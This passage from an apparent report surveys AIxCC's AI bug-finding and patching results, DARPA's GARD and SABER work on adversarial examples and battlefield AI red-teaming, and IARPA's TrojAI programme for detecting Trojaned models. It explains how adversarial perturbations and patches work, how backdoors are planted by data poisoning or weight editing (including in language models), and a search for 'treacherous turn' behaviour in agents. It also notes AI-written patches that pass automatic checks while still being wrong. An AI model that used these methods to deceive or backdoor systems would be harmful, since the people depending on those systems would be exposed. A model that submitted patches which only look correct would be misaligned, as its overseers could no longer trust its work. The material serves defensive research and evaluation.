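| Real flaws found, as first announced | 1 | 18 |

These are the combined results of all the teams, and no single system came close to 54. The improvement over the year is partly due to changes in the contest. The finalists had newer language models and bigger budgets, and they no longer had to work on the Linux kernel. In the semi-final, teams got credit for a patch only if their own system had also proved that the flaw existed. The organisers dropped this rule because it held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

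The systems examined 54 million lines of code in the final, and a patch took 45 minutes on average. DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison favours the systems because the slides count every successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle as a task, so one flaw could count several times. Total spending was $359,000, which at $152 each implies about 2,400 successes. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, so DARPA's figure probably includes duplicates.

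The cost per correct patch is a more useful figure. Based on the data in *SoK*, Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 per correct patch, and Theori, which came third, spent about $1,600. These sums cover both finding and fixing the flaws, but not the salaries of the people who spent two years building the systems. They may still be low for a serious flaw.

The real flaws, which nobody had planted, are better evidence that the systems could be useful outside the contest. DARPA first counted 18, with 12 in Java code and 6 in C. The teams supplied 11 patches, all for Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. According to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, independent engineers eventually reproduced 27. Some of these mattered little. Developers had already fixed a few, OSS-Fuzz had already found one, and others were not security problems by the project's own standards.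 The developers of Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents, tell users to expect errors of any kind when it processes a file, so they do not count an input that merely causes an error as a flaw.

### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won by a wide margin. The numbers of correct proofs and patches below are calculated from the submission counts and accuracy rates in *SoK*, and cover both real and planted flaws.

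| Team | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | $7,800 |

The top three teams differed considerably in how much they left to language models. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, combined as many methods as possible. It ran several independent flaw-finders that shared promising inputs, and eight patching agents with different strategies. Team Atlanta concluded that traditional program analysis remains essential alongside AI, though adapting it to large projects took extensive engineering.

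Trail of Bits broke the work into small, fixed steps and used a language model only where older tools fell short. It avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it thought mid-priced ones could handle problems already divided well. Theori gave its agents the most control, letting them direct most of the work. It earned more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but only 32% of its patches were correct, and the accuracy penalty dropped it to third place.

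But the scores are a poor guide to which design was best, because so many systems broke down. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, took up about a terabyte of disk space once built, which probably contributed to Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stalling partway through. 42-b3yond-6ug produced almost as many correct proofs as the winner, then lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in the code that submitted them. After its central scheduler ran out of memory, Lacrosse produced only proofs of a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. Even the winner, Atlantis, failed on every task that involved Apache POI.

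Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had kept running reliably. Much of what DARPA measured was therefore engineering. That is less interesting scientifically than a comparison of methods would have been, but a tool that fails on large projects is no use to their maintainers.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

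Automatic tests catch only the mistakes that somebody has written a test for. In the image viewer, a bad patch might enlarge the memory for each row from 100 pixels to 200. The proof would no longer crash the program and normal pictures would still open, but a file that declared 300 pixels would still trigger the flaw. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that AIxCC's organisers checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest for this reason.

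Zhang and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running a 2025 model, to measure how often patches pass automatic checks but are still wrong. They gave it the proof and crash report for each of the 63 planted flaws. Its patches passed every automatic check for 53 of the flaws, but experts found that only 33 of those patches were correct. A simpler agent taken from Atlantis did slightly worse, with 31 correct out of 57.

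The two highest-scoring contest systems did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The 38% to 46% error rate for AI patches given in a summary by Georgia Tech (2026) comes from the two agents in the later experiment. Before submitting a patch, better systems tended to test it against several proofs, fuzz the repaired program for a few minutes or have a language model criticise it. A person still had to check the result with all of these methods.

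### What became of the systems

All seven teams released their code, but for some time hardly anyone else could use it. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that every system depended on the contest's cloud setup, which closed after the final. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. Four teams added a version or a guide for running their systems locally, but combining one team's fuzzer with another's patcher still required rebuilding part of a system.

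Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, built a common platform, OSS-CRS, and moved the flaw-finding parts of Atlantis onto it, which took about eight days of one person's work. They then ran it on eight open-source projects on a single computer, with 24 hours and a $50 language-model budget for each project, and found ten new flaws, three of them serious. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, adopted the platform in April 2026, according to *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026).

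DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000 of that money, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The fourth-placed team has done especially well since the contest, with FuzzingBrain listing 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36.

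DARPA most wanted to help hospitals, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure, but they have been slower to take up the technology. A Theori researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators trusted their own security staff, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success working with the US health department on medical devices, but had to build a new system because the devices' software comes as machine code, without the readable source code that AIxCC supplied. The armed forces may also benefit. In September 2026 DARPA chose Xint, the business built on Theori's system, to look for flaws in messaging apps used in military communications, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026).

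### Whether general AI models overtook them

General models had caught up with the contest systems at patching within six months of the final. In February 2026 the Georgia Tech members of Team Atlanta tested ten combinations of off-the-shelf coding agents and models on the final's 63 planted flaws, with no special instructions. The best combination produced about 45 correct patches, according to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), while all seven contest systems together had patched 43 flaws. Claude Code with the 2025 model produced 33 correct patches.

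However, the agents had an easier job than the contest systems. They received an input that triggered each flaw, so they did not have to find it first, and they worked on one flaw at a time instead of handling dozens of tasks for six days. They still made the same kind of mistake. Between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The most common kind of wrong patch removed the flaw but changed the program's normal behaviour, and the next most common stopped the crash without fixing its cause. Letting another model choose among three agents' patches helped somewhat.

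General models have also become very good at finding flaws. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found and validated more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software, according to AWS. Anthropic then judged its next major model for this work, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous to release to the public. The AIxCC finalists whom Cybersecurity Dive interviewed were fairly unconcerned, saying that their own tools were similarly effective and much cheaper. They said a company could spend $50,000 or more running Claude on its code and learn little. However, the finalists sell or promote those tools, and no published test has compared the contest systems with the newest models on the same code under the same conditions.

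The contest systems as they stood in August 2025 have probably been overtaken, because their language models are now old. The software around the models has lasted better. OSS-CRS lets users switch to a newer model by editing a settings file, and a stronger model still needs software to run its proofs, rebuild the program and test its patches. AI companies are also building their own specialised products. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws, in November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*).

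### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Many open-source projects depend on a few people, often volunteers, who have to check every report of a flaw. AI has made these reports very easy to produce. According to Chin and colleagues, the maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that was also one of the final's targets, ended their bug bounty after AI-written submissions overwhelmed the reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video library, objected to reports from Google that described real flaws but included no patches. They called the reports "CVE slop", after the catalogue numbers that security researchers assign to flaws. Otto (2026) reported in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* that some projects had stopped accepting AI-generated reports altogether by October 2026.

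AIxCC anticipated FFmpeg's complaint by awarding more points for a patch than for proof of a flaw. Patches are only a partial answer, because somebody still has to check them. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code's attempts to patch all 63 flaws cost $120 in model fees, and an expert spent a week checking them. A maintainer who accepts the patches unchecked risks breaking the program or wrongly believing that a flaw is fixed.

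The companies whose models produce many of the reports have started to pay for some of the checking. AWS announced that it, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had together given $12.5 million to help open-source projects cope with the reports. OpenAI also started a programme called Patch the Planet in June 2026, according to *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026).

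Another approach is to filter the findings before a maintainer sees them. After AIxCC, the independent engineers reproduced each real flaw before reporting it, and Woeste suggests that future systems should also check a project's own rules on what counts as a security problem. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft tried filtering on a larger scale. They started with thousands of raw AI findings and sent 99 checked reports to six open-source projects.

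## Defending models against deceptive inputs: GARD and SABER

A neural network can mistake a tank for a school bus because someone has put a sticker on it, even if its code has no bugs like those in the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme worked on defences against such adversarial examples until 2024. A newer programme, SABER, is investigating how much they would affect robots and drones on a battlefield.

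### How tiny changes add up

To turn an input x into an adversarial example, an attacker looks for the small change δ that maximises

L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, y is the right answer and L measures the model's error. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit on it. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than 1% of the range, which few people would notice.

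A toy model shows why this can be enough. Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each of four pixels by a weight, adds up the results and answers "tank" if the total is above zero. The attacker darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative ones, each by 0.01:

| Pixel | Weight | Brightness | Contribution | Altered brightness | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
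| 1 | +1 | 0.52 | +0.52 | 0.51 | +0.51 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.51 | +0.51 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| Total | | | +0.03 | | −0.01 |

Together the four changes lower the score by 0.04, from 0.03 to −0.01, so the model no longer detects the tank, though no single change could have made the score negative. The score can shift by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the possible shift grows with the number of pixels. With 10,000 pixels and the same weights, it would be 100. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 1, which is why a model that handles camera noise well may still be easy to fool. Real networks are nonlinear, but they behave almost linearly over such small changes, with the gradient taking the place of the weights.

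An attacker can also use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that covers only a few per cent of the image but can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. Patches are a more plausible threat in war than faint changes to pixels, because an enemy can stick something on a vehicle but can rarely edit the images inside a drone's camera.

### What GARD set out to do

By 2019, researchers had proposed dozens of defences against deceptive inputs, but others had kept finding ways around them. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA described growing pessimism in the field and asked for a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against whole classes of attack, and a shared testbed to measure those defences. It planned four years of work. Every team developing defences had to protect models that interpret still images, plus audio,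 video or both. Teams could also work on data poisoning, including the kind that plants the Trojans IARPA was studying in its TrojAI programme.

Bruce Draper, who later also managed PTG, took over GARD shortly before it began. About 15 organisations took part. Universities developed most of the defences, and companies did most of the work on testing. Intel led one team with Georgia Tech, in what Intel called a multimillion-dollar effort.

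In an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, recorded about a year before GARD ended, Draper said that people were getting better at defending models without deeply understanding the threat. Cryptographers can calculate how much security a longer key adds, but nobody could make a similar calculation for a neural network. He did not expect anyone to find "one defense that will be perfect forever".

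### Adversarial training

The defence GARD used as its yardstick was adversarial training, which prepares a model by attacking it as it learns. Instead of the weights with the lowest error on the original examples, it looks for the weights w with the lowest error after an attacker has done its worst:

minimise over w the average of [ max L(f_w(x + δ), y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The software searches for the most damaging change to each example within the limit, then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered example right, and repeats this throughout training. The method does not depend on how an attacker finds the change. If the search during training was thorough, any other attack within the same limit should do little more damage.

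It has two weaknesses that DARPA pointed out at the start. Training is slow because each adjustment of the weights requires a search first, and the model learns to resist only the kind of change it was trained on. A model trained on thousands of faint, spread-out alterations may have no protection against a bright patch.

The search is also never perfectly thorough. *ARMOR++* (2026) describes retraining a detector of AI-generated images with altered examples in half of each batch. The researchers used ten search steps for each altered example and allowed changes of about 3% of the brightness range. The retrained detector still classified 94.6% of unaltered images correctly, but a strong standard attack succeeded 6.1% of the time and a newer one 19.8%. The researchers had not tuned the newer attack to this defence, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

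### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Adversarial training guarantees nothing, despite the first word of GARD's name. Randomised smoothing does. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the model gives the winning answer for a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change smaller than

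R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. It is 0 when p is 50%, 1.28 when p is 90% and 2.33 when p is 99%, so a clearer majority earns a wider safety margin.

A small δ moves the input only slightly compared with the spread of the noise, so the noisy copies of the altered image look much like those of the original, and the vote cannot change much. This holds for any model and any attacker, including one who knows everything about the defence.

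R is usually small. It limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, not the largest change to any one pixel. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, R is 0.32. Spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, that allows a change of 0.0032 to each, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. The attack in the toy example, which alters 10,000 pixels by 0.01, has a size of 1, and a patch of 10 by 10 pixels that turns black into white has a size of 10, so both fall outside the guarantee. Researchers have devised versions of smoothing for patches and for object detectors, some of them cited in *Segment and Complete* (2021), but each version covers only the changes it was designed for.

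More noise widens the margin but makes the picture harder to recognise, so accuracy falls. The defender also has to estimate p from a sample, which can take thousands of runs for one image, a heavy load for a computer on a moving vehicle. Because p is only estimated, there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. Smoothing also only keeps an answer stable, so if the model mistakes a truck for a tank, the guarantee applies to that wrong answer.

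### Why published defences kept failing

Most defences have no such proof. Their developers run some known attacks, see them fail and report success, but an attack can fail without the model being any safer. Many attacks use the gradient to find which way to change each pixel. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and these attacks fail. The model can still be fooled, though, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can look for changes that fool a similar model without it, then try them on the real one.

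*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) put thirteen published defences through this kind of test. For each one, the researchers read the paper and the code, looked for possible weaknesses, and designed an attack to exploit them. They got past all thirteen. They concluded that the original tests had been too easy, but that some of the ideas behind the defences might still help in another form.

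Before publishing, a developer can check whether a test attack is strong enough to find a model's weaknesses. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the defended model so that it is certain to have adversarial examples within the perturbation limit, then running the same attack on it. If the attack misses these known weaknesses, its failure on the original model is very little evidence of robustness. AIxCC's organisers planted flaws in software for much the same reason.

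### Armory, ART and how GARD kept score

GARD's answer was to make proper testing easier and more public. In December 2021 the programme released its tools free of charge. Draper compared this with cryptography, where people trust a method because many others have tried and failed to break it, according to DARPA (2021). The release had four main parts:

- **The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)** is a code library of attacks and defences for people who build models. It existed before GARD, which paid to extend it.
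- **Armory** is a testbed for people who evaluate models, whether they built them or bought them. It runs a defence against known attacks in set scenarios, and the tester can vary a scenario to see whether a good result survives.
- **APRICOT** is a dataset for testing object detectors against physical patches.
- **Google's self-study collection** contains defences that look plausible but are known to be broken, so that researchers can practise finding out why.

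The last of these was meant to address the problem of weak tests. DARPA also barred any organisation from working on both the defences and the testbed. The rule that performers could use only published attacks suited the problem less well, because an attack built to beat a new defence cannot have been published before the defence exists. The testbed team could adapt attacks to new settings, but the call did not introduce attackers with full knowledge of the model until the third and last phase.

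GARD's main score was the share of lost accuracy that a defence wins back:

(M − P) / (N − P)

N is the accuracy with no attack and no defence, P is the accuracy under attack with no defence, and M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence. A score of 1 means the attack no longer reduces accuracy. DARPA wanted more than 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. A second score divided the same gain, M − P, by the gain from an existing defence such as adversarial training. For sound and video, the final target for this score was 100. Even a perfect defence could reach that only if the existing one recovered no more than 1% of the accuracy lost to the attack.

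Some results from outside the programme give an idea of how hard 0.95 was. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) reports tests on 360 simulated road scenes with patches on billboards, each covering 4% to 8% of the image. Without patches, a standard object detector scored 46.6 out of 100. The table shows what three attacks did to it, how far an older defence called LGS helped, and the GARD score that these figures imply:

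| Attack | No defence | With LGS | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 30.6 | 36.5 | 0.37 |
| TIM | 34.2 | 37.8 | 0.29 |
| SIB | 31.2 | 36.4 | 0.34 |

LGS would have narrowly passed GARD's first phase on two of three attacks. The paper's own defence, which gathers more views of a scene before deciding, did better. DARPA had wanted "active" defences of this sort by the end of GARD.

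Patch defences also tend to work well only on images like those they were trained on. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested two of the best, NAPGuard and PAD, on their training dataset and on higher-resolution images from other datasets. NAPGuard's score for locating patches was 50% lower on the new images by a lenient measure and 80% lower by a stricter one. PAD, which blacks out anything it identifies as a patch, sometimes blacked out the buildings behind pedestrians.

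GARD wound down in 2024, after a last budget request of $10 million. In March of that year, Matt Turek, by then a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). He gave no scores for the defenses. The tools are probably GARD's most durable product, and Draper expected IBM to maintain ART and the contractor Two Six Technologies to maintain Armory. But GARD was basic research, and its rules excluded military systems and military data.

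### SABER: a red team for battlefield AI

SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, addresses what GARD left out. DARPA announced it in March 2025 under Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian. It aims to build an AI "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to serve as an example for others, and to give the Pentagon a way to run such tests routinely. The military has long had red teams for ordinary cybersecurity but none that could test AI in the field.

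SABER's red team attacks the whole system around a model. Bastian told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, sensors, data links or retraining data. The team can therefore combine physical objects, hacking and electronic warfare with adversarial examples. Under the rules in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the effect has to come through the AI, so the team may hack a vehicle to change what its model perceives, but not to take over the steering. The team gets no passwords or model weights in advance and has to obtain them as an enemy would.

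The red team takes part in two nine-month exercises. In the first, it tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle crossing rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make autonomous drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. Fooling one camera may not be enough, because the ground vehicle is also likely to have thermal cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

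Each exercise has four experiments, and the first sets a baseline using existing methods. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gave bidders a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. Suppose an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so P is 0.5, and that T is 0.4 and C is 0.6. If θ_P is 0.5 and the other two weights are each 0.25, the denominator is 0.5 and R is 2. The goals are to raise R above the baseline by 10%, then 20%, then 40%.

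Including time and cost is sensible, because an attack that takes six months to prepare is of little use in a battle. But it also means that R can rise without the attack doing more damage. If the team in this example prepared the same attack in half the time, R would rise by 11%, enough to meet the first goal, even though the attack would not slow the vehicle any further.

The contracts are modest. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Lockheed Martin has a $4.7 million contract, and Kitware (2026) announced one for $4 million in May to develop physical attacks for the tests. HigherGov (2026) lists 51 bids, far more than the number of awards. These companies supply methods and software, and a separate government team carries out the attacks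 and measures the results. US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency are among the partners.

DARPA had published no results by early December 2026. BAE's contract runs until January 2028, and the plan allows four months of preparation before the first exercise, so the drone exercise has probably not begun.

### Whether such attacks would work in a war

Sceptics argue that physical attacks are too fragile to matter in combat, and most of their argument comes from DARPA itself. In most published experiments, the researchers controlled what the model saw and could read its weights. In the field, a patch has to work in rain and glare, from changing angles and distances, against a system the attacker may never have examined. The published success rates are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Armies can also hide trucks with older methods, such as netting and smoke,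 that require no knowledge of the neural network.

Some physical attacks have been crude, however. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee put a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed limit sign and made a Tesla's speed system aim for 50 miles per hour over the limit, according to TechSpot's *DARPA taps Intel and Georgia Tech*. Tape does not depend on fine detail that a little glare would wash out. One of the three attacks in the simulated road scenes was also designed to work from angles of up to 60 degrees to either side, but only at distances of 1 to 25 metres, which is very close for a drone.

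Draper told the Open Source Initiative that makers of malicious software had learned to fool an AI-based virus detector as early as 2017 and had then attacked its customers. This example shows that criminals will use these methods when they are profitable. It is less relevant to attacks in the physical world, because someone who writes a malicious file controls every byte of it, and conditions such as weather don't affect what the detector receives.

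The sceptics are right about the record so far. DARPA's *SABER* still describes the attacks as "theoretical" and not practically demonstrated in operational settings. But hardly anyone has tried in public, so the lack of demonstrations is weak evidence that military systems are safe. A cheap attack also need not be reliable. A paint pattern that hid one truck in ten from enemy drones would be worth putting on every truck, and a drone that misidentified one vehicle in ten would be hard to trust with a weapon. An enemy who captured a drone and extracted its weights would no longer have to guess about the model. That would remove one of the sceptics' two main obstacles, though the weather would still be an obstacle.

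SABER's experiments should produce much better evidence on both obstacles. Part of the programme is classified, so the figures for particular vehicles and drones may never be public.

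## TrojAI: how models with hidden Trojans were built and detectors tested

Unlike GARD and SABER, which deal with an enemy who deceives a model from outside, IARPA's TrojAI programme dealt with one who had already hidden a Trojan inside the model. Between 2020 and 2024, IARPA paid research teams to write software that inspects a finished model and estimates the probability that it contains a Trojan. To test that software, a separate group trained 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

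### Why a Trojan passes ordinary tests

IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that classifies people as possible soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian, so soldiers wearing the patch would escape notice.

A careful buyer who tested the model on photographs not used in training would probably not find the Trojan. If the patch appears in 5 of 10,000 test photographs and the model gets all five wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. The Trojan stays hidden only if the patch is unusual, because a patch that most soldiers wear would appear throughout the test photographs. An attacker needs a trigger that is rare in normal use but easy to produce on demand.

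*BadNets* (2017), the first work on backdoors in image classifiers, described traffic-sign detectors trained with three different triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. On ordinary images, the detectors were about as accurate as one without a Trojan. When a trigger was present, they misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

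Reese and colleagues define a Trojan by its response to a specific trigger, but admit that this definition is hard to apply. A badly trained network may also confuse two signs consistently, and an adversarial example can make an untampered network fail much as a trigger would. A Trojan differs from these failures because somebody put it there, but an inspector sees only the network, not its history. False alarms were a serious problem throughout the programme. The testers tried to reduce them by making their models as accurate as possible and training them to resist adversarial examples, but some confusion between Trojans and other failures remained.

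### How a Trojan gets into a model

Data poisoning is the most common way to insert a Trojan in published research. The attacker adds training examples that link the trigger to the wrong answer, such as images of stop signs with a yellow square on them, labelled "speed limit". Poisoning can also work with correct labels. For one set of TrojAI models, the testers put a trigger into harmless PDF files and left them labelled as harmless. The model learned to treat the trigger as a sign of safety, so an attacker could get a malicious file past it by adding the trigger.

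An attacker may be able to poison training data without breaking into anything. Some large public datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an address after it expires can change what future users download from it. An attack can also work with very few poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although 100 were not. For the largest model, these 250 made up 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor only stopped the model from giving useful output, so the result may not hold for subtler behaviour.

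Reese and colleagues describe a method called BadEdit, which inserts a Trojan by directly editing a few of a language model's weights, using just 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Its attacks often had success rates of nearly 100%, with little effect on the model's normal performance. An attacker could edit a model while a vendor is storing it, or upload an altered copy to a public site under a name very similar to the original's. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that gave them access to other customers' private models.

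The attacker can also alter the architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations that use the weights. TrojAI excluded these attacks because a buyer can compare a model's architecture with the published design but has nothing to compare with millions of weights that the seller trained from scratch.

As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no attacker who had used a hidden trigger in the real world. Researchers had run TrojAI's detection methods on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack. These findings are only mildly reassuring, because a good Trojan is designed to go unnoticed and the detectors were unreliable on large models.

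### Why IARPA inspected finished models

The programme's call for proposals, the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), argued that protecting training data against Trojans was impractical, since datasets could already contain a billion items gathered from the public. Many developers also start with a model someone else has published and adjust it, and a Trojan can survive the adjustment. An intelligence agency that buys a model may never see the training data. IARPA therefore focused on examining the complete model when the agency must decide whether to use it.

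Under the call, detectors could not use the training data or the records of how a model was trained, rely on knowing how the attacker had inserted the Trojan, or check the model against a trusted original. They had to work without human involvement. They also could not try every possible trigger, and the testers planned to make the number of possible triggers too large for that anyway.

This made the problem harder than it sometimes is in practice. An agency that commissions a model could insist on seeing the data, and one that downloads an adjusted version of a well-known model could compare it with the original. But a method that needs only the model can be used even when the seller is dishonest or has disappeared. Reese and colleagues do not consider such a method sufficient by itself, and recommend defences at every stage of a model's production.

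### The programme and its teams

In December 2018, IARPA published a draft plan for software that could scan about 1,000 AI systems a day without human help, according to Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018). It held a proposers' day in February 2019 and issued the formal call for proposals in May, with Jeff Alstott as programme manager. Work started in 2020.

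IARPA originally planned a two-year programme. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of model and to mitigation, which means removing a Trojan while keeping the model usable. Kristopher Reese was managing the programme by its later years. The last research teams finished in December 2024, and the final report followed in January 2026.

Four organisations led the research:

- **Arm**, the chip designer, worked with the University of California, San Diego and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County.
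- **The International Computer Science Institute** is a research institute in Berkeley, California.
- **Peraton Labs**, part of a defence contractor, worked with Purdue University, Indiana University and the University of Massachusetts.
- **SRI International**, a research institute, worked with Boston University and Stony Brook University.

IARPA usually runs its programmes as tournaments, but under its 2019 call for proposals, TrojAI's performers would not compete with each other. They would hold weekly calls, publish their code and move from one stage to the next together. IARPA expected a fairly small effort, with eight to ten senior researchers, each giving a fifth of their time, and 16 to 20 students and junior researchers.

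NIST built most of the testing system and ran the public leaderboard. Johns Hopkins APL wrote open-source software for producing Trojaned models in bulk. Sandia National Laboratories and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute also helped build the datasets and analyse the results.

### Building models with Trojans

To make models for the early image rounds, the testers pasted a traffic sign onto a street photograph and added a coloured polygon as the trigger. They changed the label on some of these pictures to the attacker's chosen answer, mixed them with normal ones and trained a network on the result. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020) describes three checks on the finished network, which must do well on clean images, give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, and still recognise clean images of the signs under attack.

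Later image models had more complicated triggers. A polygon might work only on one kind of sign, only in one part of the sign or only in one colour, and a single model could contain up to four triggers. The testers also put triggers on signs that were not under attack and kept the correct labels, so that the network could not treat the polygon as an object in its own right. Other triggers, such as Instagram-style filters, changed the colour of the whole picture, which defeats a detector that looks for a small patch.

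In object detection, where a model draws boxes around the objects it finds, a trigger could make the model miss an object. In NIST's *Spotlight* (2023), a model does not detect an aircraft parked beside a red X.

Convincing Trojans were harder to build for text. The first language-model Trojans paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and the models' output exposed them. One model had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" so thoroughly that it supplied the other two words when given "mercury". For a later round, the testers trained models to answer the user's question properly and then move on to an advertisement for an invented product. These models generated new advertisements to suit the question, so there was no fixed response to look for.

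The testers also trained agents by reinforcement learning, mostly in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a green square without stepping into lava, and received a reward of

1 − 0.9·t/T

where t is the number of steps it took and T is the maximum allowed. Arriving at step 20 of 100 earned 0.82. When the trigger was present, the testers rewarded the agent for entering the lava instead. The first trigger changed the numbers in the agent's view of the grid, which a real attacker could do only by interfering with the signal from its sensors. The testers then built a more realistic version in which the trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a cross, something the agent could come across in a normal game.

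The testers also looked for a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. No agent developed this behaviour on its own, even when the rewards favoured it, but the testers could easily plant something similar by poisoning the training. The environments were very simple, so the negative result is weak evidence about more capable systems.

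The finished datasets covered six broad areas:

| Area | Datasets | Models | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | Recognising traffic signs |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | Finding objects in street scenes |
| Earlier language tasks | 6 | 6,882 | Judging whether a review is positive, answering questions from a text |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | Spotting malicious PDFs, Android apps and network traffic |
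| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | Crossing a grid or driving to a target |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | Following general instructions |
| Total | 27 | 19,264 | |

The large language models are 1% of the total but take up a quarter of the storage. Work on them began only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. The largest in TrojAI had 9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. TrojAI therefore tested detection most thoroughly on kinds of model that matter less today. The 2019 call also proposed audio models, but none of the 27 datasets is devoted to them.

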